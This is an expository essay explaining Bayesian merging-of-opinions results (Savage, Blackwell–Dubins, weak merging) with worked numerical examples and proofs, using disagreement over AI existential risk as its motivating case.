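# Merging of opinions: when Bayesian agents converge on shared evidence, when they do not, and what this means for disputes about AI risk

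## Bayesian updating and why shared likelihoods bring agreement

Merging-of-opinions theorems concern two people who assign different probabilities to a claim and then observe the same evidence. Each revises by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in light of evidence. The theorems state conditions under which their probabilities must end up close together. Savage (1972) proved one of the simplest in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, and David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best known in 1962.

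Savage cared about such results partly because they helped him answer critics of his view of probability. He held that a probability is one person's degree of belief, revealed by the bets that person would choose, and that the rules of probability only keep those beliefs consistent with one another. Critics objected that science seeks what is probably true by standards that all reasonable people share, and that a theory of personal opinion leaves no room for such standards. Savage granted that his rules do not guarantee agreement on every question, even among honest people who talk freely, but he replied in part that evidence can often bring people to agree where the rules alone do not.

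The same theorems are relevant to the current dispute over how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Some people give this a substantial probability and others a very small one. Both camps follow much the same news about AI systems, which raises the question of whether they should expect to converge. Convergence can fail because one party gives probability zero to something the other thinks possible, because the parties interpret the same evidence differently, or because the evidence would never settle the question, however long it kept coming. These failures are easier to understand after seeing a case in which agents do converge, such as the one Savage's theorem describes.

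### Odds, likelihoods and Bayes' rule

A prior is the probability an agent gives a claim before taking in some piece of evidence, and a posterior is the probability the agent gives it afterwards. The step from one to the other depends on likelihoods. A likelihood is the probability an agent gives the evidence if a hypothesis is true. In everyday English "likelihood" and "probability" are synonyms, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* calls the technical usage unfortunate. The usage can hide the difference between the probability of A given B and the probability of B given A. In the encyclopedia's example, 57% of the people who died in one population in 2000 were senior citizens. That is the probability of being a senior given that one died, which differs greatly from the probability of dying given that one was a senior.

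In symbols, with a vertical bar for "given", Bayes' rule for a hypothesis H and evidence E is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

The awkward term is P(E), the probability of the evidence all things considered. It drops out when an agent compares H with a rival hypothesis K, because the same P(E) appears in both formulas and dividing one by the other cancels it:

P(H | E) / P(K | E) = [P(H) / P(K)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | K)].

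The posterior odds of H against K, on the left side, equal the prior odds, the first factor on the right, times the likelihood ratio, the second. When K is the denial of H, a probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), and odds of o correspond to a probability of o/(1 + o). For example, a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.

Alan Turing used the odds form for codebreaking in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, which he wrote during the Second World War (Turing 2015 is the modern edition). He illustrated it with the case of a man who has died in his bed, using figures he admitted were probably wrong. Suppose one man in five dies of heart failure, and two thirds of those men die in bed, but only a quarter of other men do. The prior odds of heart failure are 1 to 4, and the likelihood ratio is 2/3 divided by 1/4, or 8/3. Multiplying them gives odds of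 2 to 3, a probability of 40%.

Turing then added two facts about the man. His father died of heart failure, which has a likelihood ratio of 2.4 on Turing's figures, and his bedroom was on the ground floor, which has a ratio of 10. If the three facts are independent given the cause of death, their ratios multiply: 8/3 × 2.4 × 10 = 64. The odds rise from 1:4 to 16:1, a probability of about 94%. Independence here means that if someone already knew the man had died of heart failure, learning where he slept would not change the chance that he died in bed. Without independence, multiplying the ratios would count some of the evidence twice.

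Codebreaking problems could involve thousands of such factors, so Turing worked with logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. His unit was the deciban, and ten decibans make a factor of ten. The three facts are worth 4.3, 3.8 and 10 decibans and the prior odds are worth minus 6, so the total is 12.1, which is 16 to 1 again. On this scale a piece of evidence adds the same amount whatever the agent believed beforehand, which makes Savage's theorem easy to prove.

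### Savage's theorem

Savage considered an agent who is sure that exactly one of a finite list of hypotheses is true and gives each a positive probability. The agent makes a long series of observations, which are independent given the hypothesis. Each hypothesis assigns every possible result a probability that stays the same from one observation to the next. Any two hypotheses assign different probabilities to at least one result, so the observations help distinguish between them.

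Savage proved that, whichever hypothesis is true, the chance that the agent's posterior for it passes any given level short of certainty, say 99.9%, approaches 1 as the agent makes more observations. In his summary, the agent is "almost certain to become highly convinced of the truth", and can work this out before observing anything. This is called convergence to the truth, which means that the agent's probability for a hypothesis goes to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false.

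Zero priors are ruled out because Bayes' rule updates a prior by multiplying it, so a prior of zero stays at zero. Savage pointed out that an agent who regards an event as virtually impossible, meaning that it has probability zero, will continue to do so whatever the evidence. A prior of exactly 0 or 1 on an open question is called dogmatic. A prior of one in a billion is low but not dogmatic, because evidence can still raise it.

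*An Approach to Consensus and Certainty with Increasing Evidence* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) restates Savage's result for two or more agents with two conditions. The agents must agree about which hypotheses have probability zero, and they must accept the same likelihoods, which must differ from one hypothesis to another. They need not agree about anything else, so one may start out 99% confident in a hypothesis and the other 1%.

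The second condition, that agents share likelihoods, is easier to meet for some hypotheses than for others. Hawthorne (2022), in *On the Nature of Bayesian Convergence*, describes likelihoods as the fairly objective part of Bayesian reasoning and priors as the highly subjective part. This is plainly right for some hypotheses. Two people may disagree about whether a coin is biased towards heads, but if "biased" means that it lands heads two times in three, they cannot sensibly disagree about how often a biased coin lands heads, because the hypothesis itself specifies the likelihoods. Few hypotheses about economies, diseases or technologies are so explicit, and Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, stress that the standard agreement results assume people know how probable each signal is in each state of the world. Savage's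 theorem does not apply to agents who disagree about likelihoods.

### Why the evidence adds up in favour of the truth

The proof of convergence also gives its speed. Suppose there are two hypotheses, H and K, and a signal that reads either "up" or "down". The probability of "up" is 2/3 if H is true and 1/3 if K is true. An "up" therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of H and doubles the odds of H, while a "down" has a ratio of 1/2 and halves them. In base 2, the agent's log-odds rise by 1 with each "up" and fall by 1 with each "down".

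If H is true, on average two thirds of the steps go up and one third go down, so the average step is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of a doubling towards H. Over 90 observations, the expected total is 30 doublings, with a standard deviation of about 9. Over 9,000 observations, the expected total is 3,000 doublings, with a standard deviation of about 89. The expected total grows in proportion to the number of observations, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root, so the random variation becomes small relative to the total. By the law of large numbers, the average of many independent steps with the same distribution approaches its expected value, which here is 1/3 of a doubling. The prior contributes a fixed number of doublings at the start, so the growing total eventually outweighs it, however large that number is.

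If K is true instead, the same calculation gives a drift of a third of a doubling per observation the other way.

Savage's argument that the drift always favours the true hypothesis, for signals of any kind, uses the reciprocal of the likelihood ratio, P(x | K) / P(x | H), where x is the result of one observation. If H is true, the average value of this reciprocal is 1, provided the same results are possible under both hypotheses. Each result x occurs with probability P(x | H), so it contributes P(x | H) × P(x | K) / P(x | H) = P(x | K) to the average, and these contributions sum to 1. In the example, the reciprocal is 1/2 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3, so its average is 1/3 + 2/3 = 1.

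The logarithm is concave, meaning that its graph bends downwards, so the average of a set of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of their average. The reciprocal of the likelihood ratio averages 1, so its logarithm averages at most log 1, which is zero. Inverting the ratio reverses the sign of its logarithm, so the average log likelihood ratio of the true hypothesis against a false one is at least zero. It equals zero only if the ratio is 1 for every result, in which case the observations don't help to choose between H and K.

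The case where some results are possible under H but impossible under K needs separate treatment, because a single such result eliminates K. If each observation has a one in ten chance of eliminating K, the chance that none of fifty observations does so is about half of one per cent. With more than two hypotheses, the same argument applies to the true hypothesis paired with each rival. Each rival's probability approaches zero, and since there are finitely many rivals, their total probability does too.

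The average log likelihood ratio is the rate of learning. Savage called it the information of one distribution with respect to another, and most writers now call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The rate varies widely from one kind of evidence to another. If "up" has probability 51% under H and 49% under K, the rate is about 0.00115 doublings of the odds per observation, so the agent needs about 870 observations for each doubling instead of three.

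An example in Turing's paper shows how a few observations can overcome a very low prior. Three intercepted messages all have V as their 17th letter and G as their 18th, which might be a rule of the cipher. Turing put the prior probability of such a rule at about one in five million. If the letters were random, a message would have that pair in those positions only once in 676 times, so each message multiplies the odds by 676, and three bring them to about 60 to 1 in favour of the rule. Turing warned that this calculation treats the fixed rule and pure chance as the only possibilities, when the pair might, for example, stand for a common pair of letters such as TH. A convergence theorem about a finite list of hypotheses has the same weakness, because it guarantees convergence to the truth only if the truth is on the list.

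### Two agents who start at 20% and 0.12%

Suppose a concerned agent starts with a probability of 20% for some claim and a sceptical agent starts with 0.12%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports these figures as the median forecasts of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 that two opposed groups gave at the end of the study, but they serve here only as example priors. Both agents accept the same likelihoods, and each observation in a run has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of the claim.

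The concerned agent's odds start at 0.25 and the sceptical agent's at about 0.0012, so the first are about 208 times the second. Each observation doubles both. The ratio between them is therefore still 208 after one observation, after ten, and after a million. In one precise sense the two agents never get any closer. Their probabilities nevertheless do:

| Observations | Concerned agent | Sceptical agent | Gap in percentage points |
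|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.12% | 20 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.48% | 50 |
| 4 | 80% | 1.9% | 78 |
| 6 | 94% | 7.1% | 87 |
| 7 | 97% | 13% | 84 |
| 8 | 98% | 24% | 75 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 55% | 44 |
| 12 | 99.9% | 83% | 17 |
| 14 | 99.98% | 95% | 5 |

The gap more than quadruples before it shrinks. It peaks at about 87 points after six observations, is still 84 points after seven, and falls to about 5 after fourteen. After twenty, it is less than a tenth of a point.

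This happens because doubling the odds changes a probability near 50% much more than one near 0% or 100%. The first observation takes the concerned agent from 20% to 33%, but the sceptical agent only from 0.12% to 0.24%. The gap widens while the concerned agent is nearer to 50% than the sceptical agent is, and narrows once the sceptical agent is nearer. They are equally far from 50% at roughly 93.5% and 6.5%, just before the sixth observation. In general, if one agent's odds are k times the other's, the gap can never exceed (√k − 1)/(√k + 1), which is 0.87 for k = 208 and one third for k = 4.

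A constant ratio of 208 is a little under eight doublings, so the sceptical agent follows the same path as the concerned agent, always a little under eight observations behind. Once the concerned agent is near 100%, its probability can barely rise, and the gap between them closes as the sceptical agent catches up.

After the first six observations, one agent is nearly certain of the claim while the other still thinks it very improbable, and their probabilities are much further apart than when they began. Yet both have applied the same rule with the same likelihoods. In proportion to the starting point, the sceptical agent has moved much more, from 0.12% to 7.1%, a factor of about 60, while the concerned agent's probability has not quite quintupled. Someone who saw only these observations could easily think that the sceptical agent was ignoring the evidence, or that the concerned agent was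 overreacting to it, but a widening gap in probability is not, by itself, evidence of irrationality or of different likelihoods.

The ratio of the two agents' odds is a better test, because it stays fixed if they see the same evidence and accept the same likelihoods. Suppose instead that the concerned agent had gone from 20% to 50% and the sceptical agent had stayed at 0.12%. The concerned agent's odds would have quadrupled while the sceptical agent's did not change, so the ratio would have risen from 208 to about 832. One could then infer that they differed over the likelihoods, or that one of them had missed some evidence or made a mistake.

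Real evidence rarely favours the same side every time. If the claim is true, the up-and-down signal described earlier takes about 18 observations on average to produce a net six doublings of the odds, and about 42 to produce fourteen. With a 51% to 49% split, fourteen doublings take some 12,000 observations, and the two agents would be far more than 20 points apart for thousands of them. If the claim is false, evidence against it brings the agents together from the start, because both began below 50%. Two halvings of the odds take them to about 6% and 0.03%.

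Savage wrote that evidence brings people to similar opinions, not to the same opinion, which follows from the fixed ratio of their odds. He added that for any programme of observation laid down in advance, however extensive, there are pairs of opinions that it cannot be expected to bring close together. For example, an agent who starts at one in a billion, which is low but not dogmatic, reaches only about 0.0016% after the fourteen doublings of the odds that bring the other two agents within 5 percentage points of each other. That agent needs thirty doublings to reach even odds. The theorem guarantees that enough evidence exists in principle for any pair of agents with non-zero priors, but it puts no upper limit on how much evidence they need.

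Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved a better-known result about disagreement. If two people share a prior but have different private information, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge (each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on), then those posteriors must be equal. The theorem does not apply to Savage's agents, who have the same evidence but different priors, so they can know each other's opinions and still differ.

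### Truth, forecasts and hypotheses

Savage's agents achieve three things that are easy to confuse. Each agent converges to the truth, which is a relation between one person's probabilities and the world. The agents also come to agree with each other, both on forecasts, giving nearly the same probabilities to what they will observe next, and on the hypothesis itself.

If two agents both converge to the truth about a hypothesis, they must also come to agree about it, since their probabilities approach the same number. But agents can agree without converging to the truth. Two agents with identical priors and likelihoods agree from the outset, and if both assign probability zero to the true hypothesis, they will go on agreeing and never come to believe it.

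Even in Savage's setting, two agents can nearly agree on forecasts while disagreeing sharply about a hypothesis. Suppose their evidence is the weak signal, which has a 51% chance of coming "up" if the claim is true and a 49% chance if it is false. When the two agents are at 94% and 7%, their probabilities for an "up" on the next observation differ by less than two percentage points, so anyone who compared only their short-term predictions would think they held much the same opinion. In Savage's setting, more observations eventually close the larger gap too, because the two likelihoods differ. If the likelihoods were equal, the agents would always make identical forecasts and would stay at 94% and 7% however many observations they shared.

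Which kind of agreement matters depends on what people need to know. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of economists assessing a policy. They want to know what the policy will do if a government adopts it, and they cannot learn that by agreeing about how often other researchers will publish favourable estimates of similar policies. The dispute about AI has the same structure. Two people could give the same probabilities to every test result and product release of the coming year and still disagree as much as before about whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100.

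## The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

Savage's theorem needs a finite list of hypotheses, independent observations and likelihoods that both agents accept. Blackwell and Dubins dropped all three requirements and compared the agents' forecasts of the data directly. They showed that the forecasts converge if one agent gives probability zero to every event that has probability zero for the other. This result extends from forecasts to a hypothesis only if the data would settle that hypothesis.

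### Probabilities over endless streams of data

Suppose someone tosses a coin forever. The complete record is an endless stream of heads and tails, and an event is a set of such streams. An event can depend on only a few tosses, such as "the first three tosses land heads", or on the whole stream, such as "the proportion of heads approaches one half". A probability measure assigns each event a number from 0 to 1, and assigns 1 to the set of all streams. It is countably additive, which means if an event divides into separate cases, even an endless list of them, its probability is the sum of theirs. For example, the probability that heads ever appears is the probability that it first appears on toss one, plus the probability that it first appears on toss two, and so on.

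A measure of this kind already determines every forecast the agent will make, because a forecast after some data is a conditional probability. Suppose an agent thinks the coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. The agent's probability of heads on the first toss is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4, and the probability of heads on both of the first two tosses is 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1 = 5/8. After one head, the probability of another is 5/8 divided by 3/4, which is 5/6.

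A measure P is absolutely continuous with respect to a measure Q if every event with probability 0 under Q also has probability 0 under P. Let Q be the measure of the agent just described, and let P be that of an agent who is sure the coin is fair. Q puts half its weight on the fair coin, so every event is at least half as probable under Q as under P. Any event with probability 0 under Q therefore has probability 0 under P, and P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q. Q is not absolutely continuous with respect to P, because the event that every toss lands heads has probability 1/2 under Q and 0 under P. When the condition holds in both directions, the measures are mutually absolutely continuous, and the two agents assign probability 0 to the same events.

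Absolute continuity concerns only which events have probability zero, so agents can satisfy it while disagreeing strongly. Nielsen and Stewart point out in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that two agents can assign the same event probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 without violating the condition, but not 0.000001 and 0.

The other definition is of the total variation distance between two agents, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event. It runs from 0, when they agree about everything, to 1. In an example from Nielsen and Stewart, two polling experts forecast an election with four candidates. One gives the candidates probabilities of 1/6, 1/4, 1/3 and 1/4, and the other gives them 1/2, 1/12, 1/4 and 1/6. They differ most about whether the first candidate will win, so the distance is 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3. When the list of outcomes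 is finite, the distance can be found by taking the outcomes to which the first agent gives more probability than the second and adding up the differences.

The distance depends heavily on how much of the future the forecasts cover. Suppose one agent is sure that a coin lands heads 50% of the time and another is sure that it lands heads 70% of the time. For a single toss, the distance between them is 0.2. For 100 tosses it is about 0.96, because the first agent gives "at least 61 heads" a probability of under 2% and the second gives it about 98%. For an endless run it is exactly 1, because the event that the proportion of heads approaches 70% has probability 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second. Two measures are called mutually singular when some event has probability 0 under one and 1 under the other.

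### What the theorem states

Let P and Q be two agents' countably additive measures over the same endless stream of data, with P absolutely continuous with respect to Q. Both agents observe the stream and update by Bayes' rule. After n observations, let dₙ be the total variation distance between their forecasts of everything still to come. Then

dₙ → 0 as n → ∞, with P-probability 1.

Mathematicians express "with probability 1" as "almost surely", and the phrase always refers to some particular agent's probabilities.

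This kind of agreement is very strong because the total variation distance is the largest gap between the agents' probabilities for any event. For it to be small, the agents must nearly agree on every question about the future at the same time. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang 2022) gives two examples of such questions for a coin: whether more than half of the remaining tosses will land heads, and whether the long-run proportion of heads is exactly one half.

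The guarantee holds under the probabilities of P, the agent who rules out at least as much as the other. In Nielsen and Stewart's phrase, P "expects to merge" with Q. The guarantee can fail under Q's probabilities, as it does when P is sure that the coin is fair and Q suspects that it has two heads. If a tail ever appears, Q learns that the coin is fair and the distance between them drops to 0 at once. As long as only heads appear, Q grows more confident that the coin has two heads while P goes on forecasting a fair coin. The distance equals Q's probability for a two-headed coin, which is 1/2 at the start and then 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9 after one, two and three heads.

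The first agent is certain that a tail will eventually turn up, and so is certain that their opinions will merge. The second assigns probability 1/2 to the distance rising towards 1 forever. Only the first agent, whose opinion is more rigid, has a guarantee of consensus, and that guarantee depends on the opinion itself.

The same thing happens when both agents are uncertain about the coin. In an exercise in QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions*, the first agent spreads probability evenly over all biases (probabilities of heads) from 0 to 1, and the second over biases from 0 to 1/2. The distance between them always equals the first agent's probability that the bias is above 1/2. QuantEcon simulated 40 coins with biases drawn from the first agent's prior. After 3,000 tosses, every distance was within 0.004 of 0 if the bias was below 1/2, and within 0.004 of 1 if it was above. The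 second agent assigns probability 1 to merging, while the first assigns it probability 1/2.

If the two measures are mutually absolutely continuous, the theorem applies in both directions and both agents expect to merge.

*Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) describes a second reading of the theorem, in which P is the process that generates the data rather than another person's opinion. An agent will then eventually forecast accurately if their measure gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the true process. This condition, called absolute continuity, is a much stronger assumption than it sounds, as the coin example below shows.

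Absolute continuity is close to necessary as well as sufficient. If it fails, some event A has positive probability under P and probability 0 under Q. No data with positive probability under Q can raise Q's probability for A above 0. On the streams where A is true, P's probability for A goes to 1, because the data eventually settle whether A is true. The distance between the agents therefore goes to 1 on those streams, which have positive probability under P. Pomatto and colleagues state the result for any Q that gives every finite run of data a positive probability, so Q can always be updated.

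Countable additivity also matters, but Savage's axioms do not require it. They allow probabilities that are only finitely additive, meaning that the sum rule holds for finite lists of cases but may fail for infinite ones. Pomatto and colleagues show that some of these opinions never merge, even when they are compatible at the start. Merging can fail because two finitely additive measures can agree about every finite run of data but disagree about events that depend on the whole stream. If an agent's opinion is a mixture of two such measures, the data always support both equally, so the agent never favours either. Countable additivity excludes this, because two countably additive measures that agree about every finite run must agree about everything.

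### The proof

The proof in QuantEcon's lecture follows a single quantity, the ratio of the probabilities that the two agents gave to the data so far:

Zₙ = P(x₁ … xₙ) / Q(x₁ … xₙ),

where x₁ … xₙ are the first n results. It starts at 1, rises when P predicts a result better than Q does, and falls when P predicts it worse. One can picture it as P's wealth after starting with one pound and betting against Q at odds that Q considers fair, each time dividing the whole stake among the possible results in proportion to P's probabilities.

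**The ratio is a martingale under Q**, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value, like a gambler's wealth in a fair game. Each new result multiplies the ratio by P's probability for that result divided by Q's. Under Q, this multiplier has an expected value of 1 by the same cancellation as in Savage's argument, which works here because P assigns zero probability wherever Q does.

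**The ratio converges.** Joseph Doob proved that a martingale that never goes below zero converges to a finite limit with probability 1. Roughly, if the ratio kept rising from 1 to 2 and falling back for ever, a gambler could repeatedly buy at 1 and sell at 2, making an unlimited expected profit from a fair game. The ratio therefore converges to a finite limit Z with Q-probability 1. It also does so with P-probability 1, because P gives probability 0 to any event that has Q-probability 0.

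Absolute continuity also ensures that P can be recovered from Q and Z. For every event A, P(A) is the expected value of Z under Q, with Z counted as 0 wherever A does not happen. This can fail without absolute continuity. If a coin is fair under Q but lands heads 70% of the time under P, the ratio has an expected value of 1 under Q after any number of tosses, but Q also gives probability 1 to the ratio shrinking to 0 as the tosses continue. P then cannot be recovered from the limit.

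Let Eₙ be Q's expectation after n results. Given absolute continuity, Zₙ = Eₙ[Z], so the current ratio is Q's expectation of its limit. With the fair coin and the suspected two-headed one, Z is 2 if a tail ever appears and 0 if none does. After three heads, Q gives the fair coin a probability of 1/9, so the expected value of Z is 2 × 1/9 = 2/9. Dividing the probabilities directly gives the same value, since P gave three heads a probability of 1/8 and Q gave them 9/16, and (1/8)/(9/16) = 2/9.

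**The limit is positive for P.** P's probability that Z is 0 equals the average of Z over the streams where Z is 0, which is 0. P is therefore certain that the ratio does not shrink to 0, even though Q may think it quite possible, as in the example.

**The distance is a ratio.** By Bayes' rule, after n results P's forecast is the same as Q's except that each possible future has its probability multiplied by Z/Zₙ. These multipliers average 1 for Q. The two agents therefore differ most about the event that contains all the futures whose multiplier is above 1, and the gap there is the average excess over 1. Since the multipliers average 1, the excesses above 1 balance the shortfalls below it, and each is half of the average absolute difference. This gives

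dₙ = Eₙ|Z − Zₙ| / (2Zₙ).

After three heads in the example, Z is 2 with probability 1/9 and 0 with probability 8/9 under Q. Its average absolute difference from its mean of 2/9 is 32/81, and dividing that by 4/9 gives 8/9, the distance found earlier.

**The numerator goes to zero.** The numerator is Q's expected error in the estimate Zₙ. The actual error shrinks because Zₙ converges to Z, but the expected error need not shrink with it. Q might always assign a tiny probability to Z being enormous, which could keep the expected error large.

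To deal with this, we pick a large number M and split Z into a capped part U = min(Z, M) and an excess V = Z − U. Let Uₙ and Vₙ be Q's estimates of the two parts. The error in Zₙ is at most |U − Uₙ| + V + Vₙ.

For the capped part, let W be the largest error in the estimates of U from some date m onwards. After m, the expected error is at most Q's expected value of W. Paul Lévy proved that an agent's estimate of a quantity determined by the stream converges to its true value, so Q's expected value of W converges to W. We can make W as small as we like by choosing a late enough m, so the capped part contributes nothing in the limit.

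For the excess, the expected value of V + Vₙ is 2Vₙ, which converges to 2V, again by Lévy's theorem. Z is finite, so on any given stream we can choose M larger than Z, which makes V zero. The whole numerator therefore goes to 0.

Meanwhile the denominator goes to 2Z, which is positive with P-probability 1. Since the numerator goes to 0, the distance also goes to 0 with P-probability 1, which proves the theorem. On a stream where Z is 0, the denominator also goes to 0 and the distance need not shrink; when the coin only ever lands heads, the distance rises to 1.

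The distance need not fall at every step. Two agents who satisfy every condition of the theorem can even both expect their next piece of shared evidence to increase it. In an example from QuantEcon, Q thinks five outcomes equally likely, and P gives them probabilities of 0, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5 and 2/5. The distance is 0.2. A first observation reveals whether the outcome is one of the first two or one of the last three. Before seeing it, P expects the distance afterward to be 0.233, and Q expects 0.3. A second observation reveals the outcome and reduces the distance to 0.

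### Why the theorem does not need shared likelihoods

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem concerns only the probabilities that each agent gives to streams of data, however the agents arrived at them. It doesn't involve hypotheses, so it doesn't require agents to accept the same likelihoods. Savage's theorem does have that requirement, and people often describe the Blackwell–Dubins theorem as if it did too, as a result about agents who have different priors but accept the same likelihoods.

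Two agents can disagree completely about likelihoods and still make identical forecasts. Suppose a coin came from either mint A or mint B. One agent believes that mint A's coins land heads two times in three and mint B's one time in three. The other believes the reverse. Both start at 50% for mint A. Each therefore thinks the coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, so the two agents agree on the probability of every possible sequence of tosses, and the distance between their forecasts is always 0. But after six more heads than tails, the first agent gives odds of 64 to 1 that the coin came from mint A, and the second gives the same odds that it came from mint B. As the tosses continue, each will become ever more certain of the opposite answer about the mint.

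Shared likelihoods are a convenient way to guarantee absolute continuity, which may be how the misstatement arose. Liang presents the theorem for two agents who have different priors over an unknown quantity, such as a coin's bias, but agree about which sets of values have probability 0 and how probable the data are for each value. If one agent gives an event in the data probability 0, the event has probability 0 for every value of the unknown quantity, except perhaps on a set of values that the agent's prior gives probability 0. The other agent's prior also gives that set probability 0, so both agents give the event probability 0. Their measures over the data are therefore mutually absolutely continuous, and the theorem applies.

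Agents whose forecasts merge must also come to agree about any hypothesis that is itself an event in the data, because the total variation distance covers every such event. "The long-run proportion of heads is above one half" is such a hypothesis, since every endless sequence of tosses makes it either true or false. A hypothesis is identified if an endless run of the available evidence would settle whether it is true. Nielsen and Stewart include this condition in their statement of the theorem by requiring "complete" evidence, which eventually settles every question on which the agents have an opinion.

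The agents must also agree about which streams would show the hypothesis to be true and which would show it to be false. Both agents in the mint example think the tosses will reveal the mint, but they interpret the tosses in opposite ways. The theorem does not apply to their joint probabilities for the mint and the tosses, because absolute continuity fails. The event "the coin came from mint A and lands heads two times in three" has probability 1/2 for one agent and 0 for the other. Agreement about likelihoods therefore does not affect whether forecasts merge, but it can greatly affect whether opinions about the underlying hypothesis do.

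### Two agents and a coin of unknown bias

QuantEcon's main example shows how slowly forecasts of the whole future can merge. Two agents see the same tosses of a coin whose probability of heads, p, neither knows. One expects mostly tails and has a Beta(1, 8) prior over p, with density 8(1 − p)⁷. The other expects mostly heads and has a Beta(8, 1) prior, with density 8p⁷. An agent with a Beta(a, b) prior gives the next toss a probability of a/(a + b) of landing heads, then adds 1 to a after each head or 1 to b after each tail. The two agents therefore start with probabilities for heads of 1/9 and 8/9, or about 11% and 89%.

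Both curves are positive for every bias strictly between 0 and 1, so the agents agree about which events have probability zero, and both expect to merge. After n tosses with k heads, their probabilities for heads on the next toss are (k + 1)/(n + 9) and (k + 8)/(n + 9), so the gap between them is 7/(n + 9) regardless of k.

The distance between their forecasts of the whole future shrinks much more slowly. An endless run of tosses would reveal the coin's bias, so this distance equals the distance between the agents' probability distributions for the bias. It starts at 0.99. QuantEcon simulated a coin with a bias of 0.65, and after 600 tosses, 64.3% of them heads, the distance had fallen to 0.23. The agents' probabilities of heads on the next toss then differed by only about one percentage point. But they still differed by 23 points on whether the long-run proportion of heads would be above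 about 64%, with one agent giving this a probability of roughly 38% and the other roughly 62%.

QuantEcon also calculated the average distance for a coin with this bias:

| Tosses | Gap over the next toss, in percentage points | Average distance over the whole future |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 6.4 | 0.52 |
| 500 | 1.4 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The gap over the next toss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, but the distance shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, because it depends on how far apart the agents' estimates of the bias are compared with their margins of error. The estimates differ by 7/(n + 9) and the margins of error shrink as 1/√n, so their ratio shrinks as 1/√n. To halve the distance, the agents need about four times as many tosses.

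The ratio Zₙ from the proof converges, as expected. For a coin of bias p, its limit is the first agent's prior density at p divided by the second's, which is ((1 − p)/p)⁷, or about 1/76 for a bias of 0.65. After 600 tosses of the simulated coin, the agent who expected heads had given the observed sequence about 59 times the probability that the other agent had. That ratio stops growing because the two agents eventually make nearly the same forecast for each new toss.

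Strictly speaking, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not cover this simulated coin. It guarantees merging on a set of streams to which the agents give probability 1. Both agents spread their probability smoothly over all possible biases, so each gives probability 0 to a bias of exactly 0.65, as to any other single value. A coin with that bias is certain to produce a stream in which the proportion of heads approaches 0.65, and both agents give probability 0 to the set of all such streams. The theorem therefore does not rule out that merging fails on those streams.

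A different result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, covers coins with one fixed bias. As data accumulate, a Bayesian agent's distribution over the bias approaches a bell curve centred on the observed proportion of heads, with a variance of p(1 − p)/n. This holds for any prior that is smooth and positive around the true bias, so if both agents have such priors, their distributions approach each other.

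QuantEcon tested the case that the theorem does cover by drawing a new bias from the first agent's prior for each of 80 simulated streams. After 500 tosses, the distance was below 0.30 on 14% of the streams, and its average was 0.49. After 2,000 tosses, it was below 0.30 on 68% of them, and its average was still 0.30. The five slowest streams came from coins with biases below 0.004. The first agent gives such biases a prior probability of about 3%, but the second gives them less than one in ten billion billion, so the second agent needs many tosses before it considers them plausible. These results are consistent with the theorem, which sets no limit on how long merging may take.

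The fixed coin also shows how strong an assumption the theorem requires on its second reading, in which P is the true process. Each agent's forecast of the next toss approaches the right answer, 65%. But each agent continues to give probability 0 to the long-run proportion of heads being exactly 0.65, which is certain for this coin. The distance between either agent's forecast of the whole future and the truth therefore stays at 1, even as the two agents merge with each other. In this example, an agent's forecasts of the whole future merge with the truth only if the agent's prior gives the exact true bias a positive probability, for instance because that bias is on a finite list of candidates.

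### Weak merging

Few practical decisions depend on whether a long-run proportion is exactly 0.65. Economists came to the same view while studying when players in a repeated game who learn about each other would end up in a Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best reply to everyone else's. Players who care less about later payoffs than earlier ones have little use for accurate forecasts of the remote future. With such games in mind, Kalai and Lehrer (1992), in *Weak and strong merging of opinions*, distinguished the kind of merging that Blackwell and Dubins had proved from a less demanding kind.

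Two agents' opinions merge weakly if their forecasts of the near future converge. Miller and Sanchirico define this using only forecasts of the next observation, while QuantEcon uses forecasts over any fixed number of observations. The two definitions are equivalent, because a forecast of the next ten observations is a chain of ten one-observation forecasts. According to Noguchi (2015), weak merging is enough for players to learn to play a Nash equilibrium, and later research has mostly focused on it.

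Agents can merge weakly without merging in the stronger sense. In another of QuantEcon's examples, two agents observe a series of noisy measurements. One believes that every measurement has mean 0, and the other believes that measurement number m has mean 2/√m. Both expect bell-shaped noise with standard deviation 1. After 100 measurements, the distance between their forecasts of the next one is only about 0.08, and it keeps falling towards 0. But the distance between their forecasts of the whole future is always 1, because they disagree about a long-run average. This average is calculated by dividing each measurement number m by √m, adding up the first n results, and dividing the total by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. As n grows, one agent is certain that it will approach 0 and the other is certain that it will approach 2, and no finite amount of data changes either agent's mind.

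If the second agent had instead expected measurement m to average 2/m, the agents would have merged in the strong sense too. After 100 measurements, their distance over the whole future would have been 0.08. A lasting difference of this kind prevents strong merging only if its squares add up to infinity over all future measurements. The sum is finite for 2/m but infinite for 2/√m, whose squares are 4/m, so in that case the small disagreements still to come always amount to a complete disagreement.

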